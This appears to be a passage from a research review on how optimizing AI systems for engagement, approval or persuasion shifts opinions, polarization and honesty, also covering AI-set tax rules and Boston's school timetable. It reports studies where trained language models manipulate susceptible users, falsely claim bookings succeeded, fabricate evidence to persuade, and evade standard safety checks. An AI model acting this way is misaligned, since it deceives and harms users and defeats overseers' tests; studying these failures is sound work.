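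One such change is population-based training, in which several learners run in parallel and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. Even if each learner counts only its immediate reward, this selection favours whatever has led to good results by the end of an interval. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which one of two moves lowers the learner's current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. A learner that counts only its immediate reward should never make that move. Learners trained in the ordinary way almost never did, but large populations under selection often learned to make it.

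The researchers then simulated a news recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever topic it placed first and used the service less if the top article didn't suit them. With selection, predictions became accurate sooner, users' interests changed more, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, only one type of user typically remained. A recommender can become more accurate by losing the people it predicts badly. Selection increased these shifts only among learners that were right more than 60% of the time, and among weaker ones it produced less change than ordinary training.

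Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

Companies may apply a similar kind of selection. If a company repeatedly tests rankers and keeps the one that brings the most users back, it is selecting for results over weeks or months, even if every ranker scores one post at a time. A few tests a year select much more weakly than the thousands of steps in a simulation, so this might have little effect on opinions in practice.

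### Which changes in preference are acceptable?

Kasirzadeh and Evans also considered solutions to a related problem, *reward tampering*, in which a system interferes with the calculation of its own reward. User tampering leaves the calculation intact but changes the person doing the clicking. Several solutions require that people's true preferences have no influence on what the system observes. A recommender can't meet this condition because it learns from clicks, which depend on preferences.

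Another solution is to score recommendations against a fixed model of the user, so that changing the real user doesn't raise the score. But the model will be wrong once the user becomes interested in politics for their own reasons, and updating it from clicks would bring back the incentive to change the user. Designers would need to separate the changes the system causes from those that would have happened anyway.

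Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to estimate this before a recommender goes live. They train a neural network on past records of what users were shown and what they chose. The network infers the preferences behind each choice and how those preferences develop, so designers can simulate the same users under a new recommender. They then compare the result with *safe shifts*, which are changes in preference that they are willing to trust. The distance from a safe shift is

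D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

where xₜ is the item the user chose at time t, uₜ is the user's preferences under the new recommender, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the preferences they would have had under the safe shift. D is large when people enjoy what they choose only because the recommender has changed them. A large D is a reason to investigate, not proof of manipulation.

Carroll and colleagues use two safe shifts. One is no change from the user's initial preferences, and the other, the "natural shift", is how preferences would develop if a recommender chose content at random. They tested the method on simulated users whose choices were more predictable in some regions of opinion than in others, which gave a recommender an incentive to move them to the more predictable regions. The table shows total scores over a ten-step session.

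| Recommender | Engagement | Value of the same choices under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender gained the most engagement, but users would have found its choices worthless by their original preferences. The one-step recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. The penalty kept preferences close to both baselines but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it left the system with less engagement than the one-step recommender, which a company could run without long-horizon training or a penalty.

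Those figures come from training and scoring with full knowledge of how the simulated users worked. When the researchers used the neural network's estimates instead, the long-horizon recommenders with and without the penalty ranked in the same order, but the estimates overstated the combined score of the one without it, giving 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. An audit with such a tool could therefore detect a large difference between recommenders but miss a small one.

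Choosing a baseline is a harder problem. Using initial preferences treats every change of mind as suspect, even one based on good evidence. Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing an incentive to change people's preferences from adding an incentive to preserve them, and they often prefer the former because it leaves room for persuasion by argument. A random feed allows change, but it reflects the site's catalogue, so if most of the political posts are hostile, the feed will be too. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the random feed also shifted users' preferences, in the opposite direction from the long-horizon recommender. Their ideal baseline is how someone's preferences would develop if they could see and consider all available content, but nobody can do that, so there is no data for it.

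### Systems rewarded for moving opinion

Researchers have also built systems whose objective is to change opinions. The change in opinion is then intended, but its effect on conflict may not be. Siahkali, Samadi and Kebriaei (2024), in *Towards Opinion Shaping*, simulated 200 users with opinions spread evenly between −1 and 1. They used RL to control a group of bots and rewarded it for raising the average opinion. With 20 bots, the average rose from about 0 to 0.56. Polarization also fell, although the reward did not include it, with the standard deviation of users' opinions dropping from about 0.58 to 0.07.

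These simulated users were easy to persuade because they interacted most with people they disagreed with and moved towards those people's opinions. In a related test, Siahkali and colleagues trained a system to place adverts on a limited budget. When they halved both how far people moved and how strongly they preferred disagreement, the same budget shifted the average opinion to 0.32 instead of 0.85, and opinions stayed widely spread.

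Other systems are designed to divide people. In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) gave recommenders rewards designed to shift simulated users' political beliefs, toward polarization in one experiment and depolarization in another. Sparr says the thesis doesn't try to prove that this happens now, or even that current systems could do it. According to *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026), Zareer and Selmic (2025) used reinforcement learning to learn manipulation strategies in a network model.

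Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues replaced the equations of such models with language models that play the members of a network, write posts and revise their opinions after reading others' posts. The manipulators followed preset strategies and did not learn. Even a small number of them considerably increased both polarization and the average extremity of opinion. These two measures can change independently. For example, if everyone holds an opinion of 0.9, extremity is high but polarization is zero. Assigning some users to counter the manipulators and changing who saw which posts both reduced the damage, but neither generally returned the network to where it would have been without manipulation.

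Language models may be poor stand-ins for voters, however. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026) ran opposing campaigns in populations of 30 such agents and compared them with matched runs without a campaign. Opinions drifted and became more alike even when nobody campaigned. Beyond this drift, changes in opinion depended more on how well evidence supported a claim than on which side was campaigning. Some of the models assigned to campaign didn't argue for their assigned position. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues also used a baseline without manipulators, so drift alone doesn't explain their result. But how easily extreme posts swayed their agents may reflect the language model rather than how people behave.

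### Language models trained on users' approval

Chatbots can learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings much as feeds learn from clicks. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from users simulated by another language model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a small language model that had already had safety training. Each round of training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

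When users asked political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view they seemed to hold, however extreme. This is flattery rather than preference shifting, because the users already held those views. The flattery might strengthen their views, but the training did not reward the model for that.

A second setting came closer to preference shifting. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and tended to rate later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic because it assumes that the harmful choice always leads to a good experience in the short term.

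"On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" tests what happens when few users reward bad advice. In conversations resembling therapy, only 2% of users approved of encouragement to do something harmful. The model trained on user feedback learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between the trained model and the original.

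A model can raise its score by treating even a small group of users differently. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and approve only of harmful replies, while everyone else approves only of good ones. A model that treats everyone well pleases 98% of users, and one that can identify the susceptible 2% can please them all. When the model is unsure who is susceptible, a harmful reply raises its expected score only if the user is more likely than not to be in that group. For that, the model needs a cue more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among others. The simulated users came with descriptions written to separate the two groups. Williams and colleagues found that the exact wording didn't matter, but real users might not give such clear signs until a chatbot has a long record of their conversations.

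The safeguards tested worked only partly. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings but backfired in a test where the chatbot's attempts to book a ticket failed. With the filter, the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead of falsely claiming that the booking had succeeded, as it had learned to do without the filter.

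All of this happened in conversations of one or two turns. Extending the horizon to as many as ten steps did not significantly increase harm, which Williams and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Their results don't confirm that longer horizons are worse, though better training methods could change that.

### What assumed users can and cannot show

The main objection to this research is that nearly all the people in it are simulated. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarizing rule themselves. Krueger and colleagues say the users in their news simulation change because they were designed to, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would benefit from manipulation. The models also contradict one another. Opposing articles make Kasirzadeh and Evans's users more partisan, but opposing views draw people closer together in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, where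 a recommender using the same strategy would moderate its users.

The simulations are therefore good evidence that if showing certain content makes people easier to satisfy later, ordinary learning algorithms can learn to exploit this. They don't establish whether changing real political opinions has that effect. The experiment that switched on X's ranked feed gives a partial answer, since it changed some policy views. But it didn't test whether those changes made people click more, and unless they do, a learning algorithm can't raise its score by causing them.

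The learner must also be able to detect the gain. A standard test needs about 39,000 people in each of two groups to reliably distinguish a click rate of 51% from one of 50%. A large platform has enough users for this, but a local campaign doesn't. Even a large platform would struggle to trace a change in someone's clicks next month to one of the thousands of posts they saw this month.

The closest evidence from real people concerns approval rather than political opinion. Williams and colleagues cite a user study by Wen and others (2024), which found that training a language model on human ratings can make it better at convincing people that wrong answers are right. This supports the idea that systems learn to influence whoever scores them, but it doesn't show a lasting change in what anyone wants or believes about politics.

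### Horizons in deployed recommenders

Little is public about how far ahead real recommenders optimize. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most had traditionally been short-sighted, but that optimizing long-term engagement was a growing trend. They mention work led by YouTube and Meta, among others, that significantly improved real-world performance. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite Facebook's 2018 description of a platform for applying reinforcement learning in its products. Both papers establish that large companies have used these methods, but neither gives a discount factor for a live feed.

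Even a published discount factor, γ, would be hard to interpret without the length of a step. As a rule of thumb, a system's time horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.999 means about 1,000 steps. If a step is one post, that might be a few days of scrolling. If a step is one day, it is almost three years, which is long enough for an opinion to change.

X's published formula scores one post at a time, but it doesn't show how the company chose the weights. If engineers kept the weights that brought the most people back over several months, the system as a whole optimizes over a longer period than the formula does.

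## What happens to honesty and tone when language models are trained to win votes or change minds?

In most experiments, language models optimized for persuasion made more false or unsupported claims. The increase ranges from about one more speech in a hundred containing such claims to several more fabrications per conversation. Evidence about tone is more limited, and nearly all of it comes from simulated audiences.

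### Training on simulated votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the election task, a model read the biography of a US congressional candidate and wrote two versions of a one-paragraph speech. It was instructed to make the speech as compelling as possible while staying faithful to the biography. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, then played twenty voters who chose between the two versions. It based the voters on short character sketches, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

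El and Zou used two training methods. *Rejection fine-tuning* trains the model to reproduce the speech most voters preferred and discards the other. *Text feedback* does the same and also trains the model to predict what each voter thought of the speeches. Neither method rewards or penalizes honesty. The trained models then competed against their untrained versions by writing speeches for 1,024 new candidates, and GPT-4o checked every speech for unsupported figures and populist language.

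| Model and training | Win rate against untrained version | Speeches with unsupported figures | Speeches with populist language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 5.70% | 26.69% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 6.97% | 30.01% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 7.23% | 29.87% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 5.08% | 23.02% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 6.41% | 24.45% |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 6.41% | 24.97% |

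The paper's abstract reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but these figures come from different models. Llama trained with text feedback achieved the 4.9% gain, with 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populist rhetoric. The abstract's disinformation and populism figures come from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points in vote share.

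The absolute changes are small. Qwen's 22.3% increase means that 71 of 1,024 speeches contained unsupported figures, up from 58. Two independent samples of that size would differ by at least this much about one time in four by chance. All four trained versions moved in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation. El and Zou ran the check three times, but this doesn't show how much the results would vary if they retrained the models.

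### What the checks count

El and Zou's disinformation check flags a speech if it contains numbers or other quantitative claims that are missing from the biography. It therefore flags correct statistics that the model drew from elsewhere and misses false claims that aren't quantitative. The populism check looks for charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken". The untrained models already used such language in about a quarter of their speeches, perhaps partly because candidates use it in their own biographies. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 speeches for each check.

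In one example, the untrained model described a candidate as a "defender of our Constitution", while the trained versions described him as opposing "the radical progressive left's assault" on it. The trained versions portray the other side as an enemy, as people do in destructive conflict. El and Zou treat populist language as a sign of misalignment because it can oversimplify problems, erode trust and divide people, but they acknowledge that it can also express real public sentiment.

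The researchers repeated the experiment with voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language again increased in all four trained versions, by 19.3% on average. Disinformation did not change on average, because a 12% fall in one version offset increases of 2% to 8% in the others. The evidence that this training makes speeches more populist is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them less accurate.

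The results also give a rough estimate of r, the correlation between a draft's hostility and its vote score. Picking the better of two drafts raises the vote score by an average of 0.56 standard deviations. If populism follows a bell curve and the trained model reproduces exactly what voters selected, the increase from 26.7% to 30.0% implies an r of about 0.17 for Qwen. The figure for Llama is about 0.1. On this estimate, populist speeches were slightly more popular with voters played by GPT-4o mini, but real voters could differ.

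El and Zou warn of a race to the bottom, but the two drafts the audience chose between in training came from the same model and promoted the same candidate. The experiment shows how an audience's choices change one campaign's messages, but it doesn't include a rival who copies or answers them.

### When success and dishonesty diverge

El and Zou also trained the models to write social media posts about news articles. With text feedback, the share of Qwen's posts with unsupported figures rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, which the abstract reports as a 188.6% increase in disinformation. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, although the trained model won 52.4% of comparisons with its untrained version. Even after training, Qwen's posts contained unsupported figures less often than Llama's.

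In the sales task, rejection fine-tuning raised misrepresentation in Qwen's product descriptions from 0.91% to 1.43%, but simulated customers preferred the trained model's descriptions in only 50.08% of comparisons, so their choices may not explain the increase. Fine-tuning can itself make a model less truthful. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that truthfulness fell by a similar amount whether researchers fine-tuned models on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or on Reddit posts. El and Zou would need a comparison model trained on randomly chosen drafts to isolate the effect of the audience.

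El and Zou tested only the sales result on people. Thirty-eight participants compared product descriptions written by Llama before and after text-feedback training, and chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. Simulated customers had chosen it 55.9% of the time, so they predicted people's choices well in this case, but nobody has shown that real voters would prefer the trained models' speeches. El and Zou note that real audiences can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications.

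### Persuasion tests with 76,977 people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on one of 707 political issues from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and a version of GPT-4o with web search rated their accuracy. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages.

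To make models more persuasive, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o as a *reward model*, using 56,283 conversations. It predicted how much a participant's opinion would change, without taking into account whether a reply was true. At each turn, the persuading model drafted 12 or 20 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. A campaign might use the same best-of-N selection on speeches.

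The reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform drafts, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence moved participants' opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to a participant's views or background added only 0.43 points on average.

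The table shows how several changes affected persuasion and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on the most persuasive past conversations (open models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
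| Telling Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

Accuracy fell most when already persuasive models were told to use facts. With that instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It also made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10. A typical person heard around ten inaccurate claims instead of about two, but also roughly twice as many accurate ones.

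Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across the conditions they tested. In those most persuasive conversations, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%.

Training doesn't have to make a persuasive model less accurate. Training a model to imitate successful conversations improved its accuracy, though it did not significantly increase persuasion. The experiments provide little evidence about conflict because they measured agreement with policy positions and the accuracy of claims, and a model can politely change someone's view on housing with false statistics.

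### Against debaters and canvassers

Newer models have outperformed people who persuade for a living. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Participants weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a person. In the policy discussions, AI moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary crowd workers did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite competitive debaters. The debaters had researched the issues in advance and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

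The researchers then let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but the debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points. They matched it only when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length. Without the limit, the AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. The limit cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

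AI also persuaded people to give away money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more.

The share of inaccurate claims varied widely between models. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Whether AI makes campaigning less honest therefore depends partly on which model a campaign uses and whose messages it replaces. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that existing political advocacy is often selective or misleading too.

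### Are false claims more persuasive?

A persuasive model might make more false claims because false claims persuade better than true ones, or because it makes more claims of every kind. The 2025 experiments favour the second explanation. When Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. Telling Llama to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

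The 2026 experiments support the same conclusion. The number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups of human and AI persuaders, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims were similarly associated with persuasion. Listeners apparently couldn't tell them apart, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied.

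Optimizing for persuasion can favour false claims even when they are no more convincing than true ones. In the 2025 study, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Suppose this relationship is causal and a model has 15 accurate facts that support its case. Adding ten unchecked claims would then gain it about three points, whether they are true or false. Fabrication raises the score by giving the model more to say, so a model with enough accurate facts would not need to fabricate.

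Both studies measured the link between claims and persuasion in conversations about policy, so that link may not hold for all campaign messages. Slogans and attack adverts contain few checkable claims, and their effect may depend more on tone.

### Can training prevent dishonest persuasion?

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen models as prosecutors. The models argued cases from London's Old Bailey criminal court before a juror played by another language model. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so a checker could identify claims that had no basis in it. The reward was the increase in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted after three rounds of argument, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

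When the juror began with only a 10% belief in guilt, training raised the smaller model's effect on belief from 49 to 86 percentage points and the larger model's from 37 to 86. Fabrications rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also pressed the juror more directly, for example by urging it to update its belief. Fabrications also increased when Wei and colleagues tested the same models on selling houses and giving nutrition advice.

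Some of this may be confusion rather than deliberate lying. When the researchers asked the models whether fabricated claims were true, models with more training accepted more of them. Models also made more mistakes when they answered in their role as prosecutor. After training to recognize fabrications, a model did so with close to 100% accuracy, but it used dishonest and coercive tactics about as often as before.

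Written guidance and examples of honest persuasion reduced such tactics at first, but the effect faded as training continued to reward belief change. A direct penalty worked better. Leaving out the formatting bonus, the new reward was

final belief − initial belief − 0.3 × number of types of bad tactic used

The list of bad tactics included false information, misrepresentation, threats and pretending to have authority. Because of the penalty, each type of tactic was worth using only if it raised the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. With the penalty and written guidance, the number of types used per case fell by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. But the models' effect on belief grew by only about a quarter, compared with 76% and 132% when the reward counted belief alone.

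Adding examples of honest persuasion from a stronger model gave a better balance, with bad tactics falling by 72% and 61% while persuasion grew by 31% and 49%. Most of the reduction was in coercion, and distortion was harder to remove. The penalty formula may be one reason, because it counts types of tactic rather than individual uses, so a model that has fabricated one piece of evidence can fabricate five more without increasing the penalty.

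The same language model served as the juror, applied the penalties and measured the results. The trained models may therefore have learned partly to avoid tactics that this model could detect. A test with human judges would show whether they had become more honest.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern without changing a model's parameters. AI agents competed for simulated contracts and rewrote their own strategies after seeing the results. When the rules allowed deception, one agent's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after it revised its strategy, and its deceptive claims increased. But in one pairing, the same agent won less often when its instructions allowed deception (66% of contests) than when they did not mention it (80%). GPT-4o both chose the winners and checked for deception, so these results may not apply to human clients.

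### Real campaigns and real voters

Campaigns now reportedly use AI for text conversations with voters, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. They also cite experiments by Lin and others (2025) in which conversations with AI changed people's voting preferences. But people in an experiment may be more willing to listen than voters are. In the 2026 study, paid participants discussed policy for a median of 14 minutes. Few voters may want to talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long.

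The effects also faded. The researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months. In the policy experiments, AI's effect dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. If a campaign had such conversations with 5% of voters, the remaining effect on average opinion across the electorate would be only about 0.1 points. Repeated conversations might preserve more of the effect, but nobody has tested this over a whole campaign.

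There is little evidence so far that voters discount arguments they know come from AI. Research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But news that a party's chatbot has been inventing statistics may affect voters more than a label in a survey does. The party could then lose votes even among people who never used the chatbot, and experiments with separate conversations would not measure that loss.

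Rival campaigns could also expose false claims. In a debate, an opponent can challenge a weak argument, whereas participants in the large persuasion experiments heard only one side. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) argues that training models to persuade a judge in debates can produce reasoning that carries over to new problems better than training on correct answers does, but better reasoning doesn't establish that the debaters are more honest.

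If rivals persuade voters separately, their effects on opinion may cancel out, but voters would still hear false claims from both. In the most persuasive conversations of the 2025 experiments, models made about 22 claims per conversation, six or seven of them inaccurate. A voter who had one such conversation with each side would hear about 13 inaccurate claims and might end up with the same opinion as before. Researchers would have to let voters talk to both sides and check what they believe afterwards to find out whether rivals correct each other's false claims or only add more.

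## What happens when optimizers choose policy or act for a state?

In simulations, optimizers that set policy have found tax and sharing rules that score higher than standard ones, but the simulated people cannot resent a rule or distrust each other because of it, as real people can. In Boston, public opposition forced the school district to withdraw an optimized timetable within weeks. In simulated crises between states, language models often escalate without being trained to, partly because some of the games reward escalation.

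### A planner that learns to tax

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) used reinforcement learning to design income taxes for a simulated economy. Four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses to earn coins. More skilled workers earn more from each house. A simulation lasts ten tax years, and at the start of each year a planner sets a tax rate for every income bracket. The revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The planner can see trades and incomes but not skill. Every worker faces the same rates, according to an earlier version of *The AI Economist* (2020).

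Learning happens on two levels. Each worker learns to maximize its own utility over time:

utility = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

C is the worker's coins, L is the worker's total labour, and η sets how quickly an extra coin loses value as the worker gets richer. The planner learns to maximize social welfare. In one version of the experiment, welfare is equality × productivity, where equality runs from 0 to 1 and productivity is the workers' total earnings. An economy that earns 100 coins with an equality of 0.5 scores 50, while one that earns 80 with an equality of 0.7 scores 56, so the planner would give up a fifth of output for that gain in equality. In the other version, welfare is a weighted average of the workers' utilities, with more weight given to workers with low incomes.

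Training the workers and the planner at the same time is unstable, because workers change their behaviour whenever taxes change, and a tax that worked before may fail. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers under random tax rates first. Once the workers could respond sensibly to many tax schedules, the planner began to optimize and both adapted together.

In a simple economy where each worker makes a single decision, the planner arrived at nearly the same taxes as the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which is optimal there. In the trading economy, the planner's equality × productivity score was over 12% higher than the formula's with four workers and 8.6% higher with ten, and weighted utility was over 8% and 2% higher, respectively.

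Saez's formula did worse because it assumes that one worker's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. In the four-worker economy, only the most skilled worker earned enough to reach the bracket from 204 to 510 coins. But when the rate in that bracket rose, the two least skilled workers also earned less, because the skilled worker bought less wood and stone from them and prices fell. The learning planner could account for this effect because its objective included everyone's income.

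### How the workers gamed the tax

The planner's tax schedule in the four-worker economy had its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest rates in the brackets on either side. High earners learned to lower their tax by moving income between years. Suppose a tax takes 10% of the first 40 coins a worker earns in a year, 50% of the next 120, and 10% of anything above 160. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 128 in total. One who earns 300 in the first year and 20 in the second pays only 80. Zheng and colleagues did not see this behaviour under a version of the US federal schedule, whose rates rise with income.

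The planner's gains already account for this gaming, since it trained alongside workers who did it. But real taxpayers can also hide income, move abroad or vote the government out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of tax schedules depends on people not responding in ways the model leaves out, and on which measure of welfare the researchers choose. The choice of measure did affect the results, since Saez's formula always beat the federal schedule on weighted utility but often lost to it on equality × productivity.

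Neither objective includes trust or a sense of fairness, and the simulated workers have no opinions about the tax or about one another. The most skilled worker paid 46% more to the others under the learned taxes than under the alternatives, and could respond only by changing how it worked and traded. The simulation therefore could not show whether such a tax would set real taxpayers against each other. Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready to be used as real policy. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up on pandemic policy, likewise does not endorse using its learned policies.

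### Letting people vote on the rule

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a system to find a rule that people would vote for, so that the researchers didn't have to define welfare themselves. Four people play a game in which each repeatedly decides how many of their coins to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players.

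Suppose one player has 10 coins, the other three have 2 each, and all four put in all their coins. The fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6. A *libertarian* rule pays people in proportion to the coins they put in, so the richer player gets 16 and the others get 3.2 each. A *liberal egalitarian* rule pays people in proportion to the fraction of their own coins they put in, so everyone gets 6.4. The richer player loses 3.6 coins by contributing and so has a reason to stop. A *strict egalitarian* rule pays everyone the same whatever they put in, which rewards people who contribute nothing.

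The researchers trained neural networks to imitate thousands of earlier players and then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. Next, they asked new people to play under two rules and vote for the one they wanted to play again for money.

| Rival to the learned rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Human referees trained for about an hour | 63.3% |
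| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Rule trained on simulated "rational" players | 57.2% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |

The learned rule had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian one when starting wealth was most unequal, with 47.4% of the vote.

The learned rule broadly followed the liberal egalitarian principle, so it favoured poorer players at the richer player's expense. It also returned almost nothing to players, rich or poor, who put in less than about half of their coins.

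The richer player still had some protection, because the others needed those 10 coins. When wealth was unequal, the rule trained on "rational" players paid mainly the other three. Real players in the richer position soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less, and the rule lost the vote. A minority whose contributions nobody needs would have no such protection. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and suggest adding safeguards to the objective, much as laws protect minorities. They also say that their results don't support government by AI.

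The votes used in training were themselves a proxy. In pilot studies, the best predictor of someone's vote was their payout relative to their starting coins, so the simulated players voted on that alone. A rule that made players resent one another would have lost simulated votes only if it also changed payouts. Real voters could take resentment into account, but a vote doesn't record how strongly they feel.

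### Language models as taxpayers

Newer simulations use language models to play the planner, the taxpayers or both. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a planner proposes tax rates based on the US federal brackets, and workers with assigned personas adjust to them over a simulated tax year. The planner then receives a record of the results and proposes new rates. This is "in-context" reinforcement learning, in which the model works from the results in its prompt and its parameters don't change. In *TaxAgent* (2025), a language model sets taxes for simulated households, and the study reports more equality without a substantial loss of productivity.

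These populations could in principle reveal effects that coin-maximizing workers cannot. A researcher could ask a simulated nurse whether a tax is fair, or whether she trusts her neighbours less since it began. But real nurses might answer differently, and Nasim and Fay found that such agents' opinions drift even when nobody tries to influence them. A study of a tax's effect on trust would therefore need a matching population whose taxes stay the same, and a comparison with real people's answers.

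### Boston's school timetable

Boston's school district was spending more than $100 million a year on transport when it turned to optimization in 2017. Staggered start times let one bus serve several schools, so the timetable affects how many buses a city needs. MIT researchers Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin built an algorithm that chose start times for all the schools together. Their goals included cutting transport costs, starting school later for teenagers, who tend to sleep too little when it starts early, and reducing the number of young children who get home late in the afternoon.

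In December 2017 the city's school committee unanimously approved the policy behind the new timetable, and the district published the times. Most schools would have changed their hours. Some primary schools would have started at 7:15 a.m. and sent children home in the early afternoon, when many parents would still be at work. Parents protested at meetings and in petitions, and the district withdrew the plan before the end of the month.

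The goals gave little or no weight to how a new timetable would disrupt families who had arranged their jobs and childcare around the old one. Parents' anger at this was an agnostic side effect, but it became strong enough to stop the plan.

The protests don't show that the new timetable was worse overall. Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts argued at the time that people should not blame the algorithm for doing what officials had asked. The old timetable gave wealthier and whiter schools more of the popular start times, and the new one was meant to share them more fairly. Families set to lose a good start time had a clear reason to protest, while those set to gain one may have been less organized or less certain of the benefit. Anger at the new times is also hard to separate from anger at how suddenly the district announced them.

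The same researchers' work on bus routes caused far less trouble. Boston cut about 50 buses and saved around $5 million a year without changing any school's start time.

### Patrols that confirm their own data

A police force that patrols where it has recorded the most crime also determines where it will record crime next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with one officer and two districts. Each day the officer visits one district, with a probability equal to that district's share of past crime records, and adds any crime discovered there to the records.

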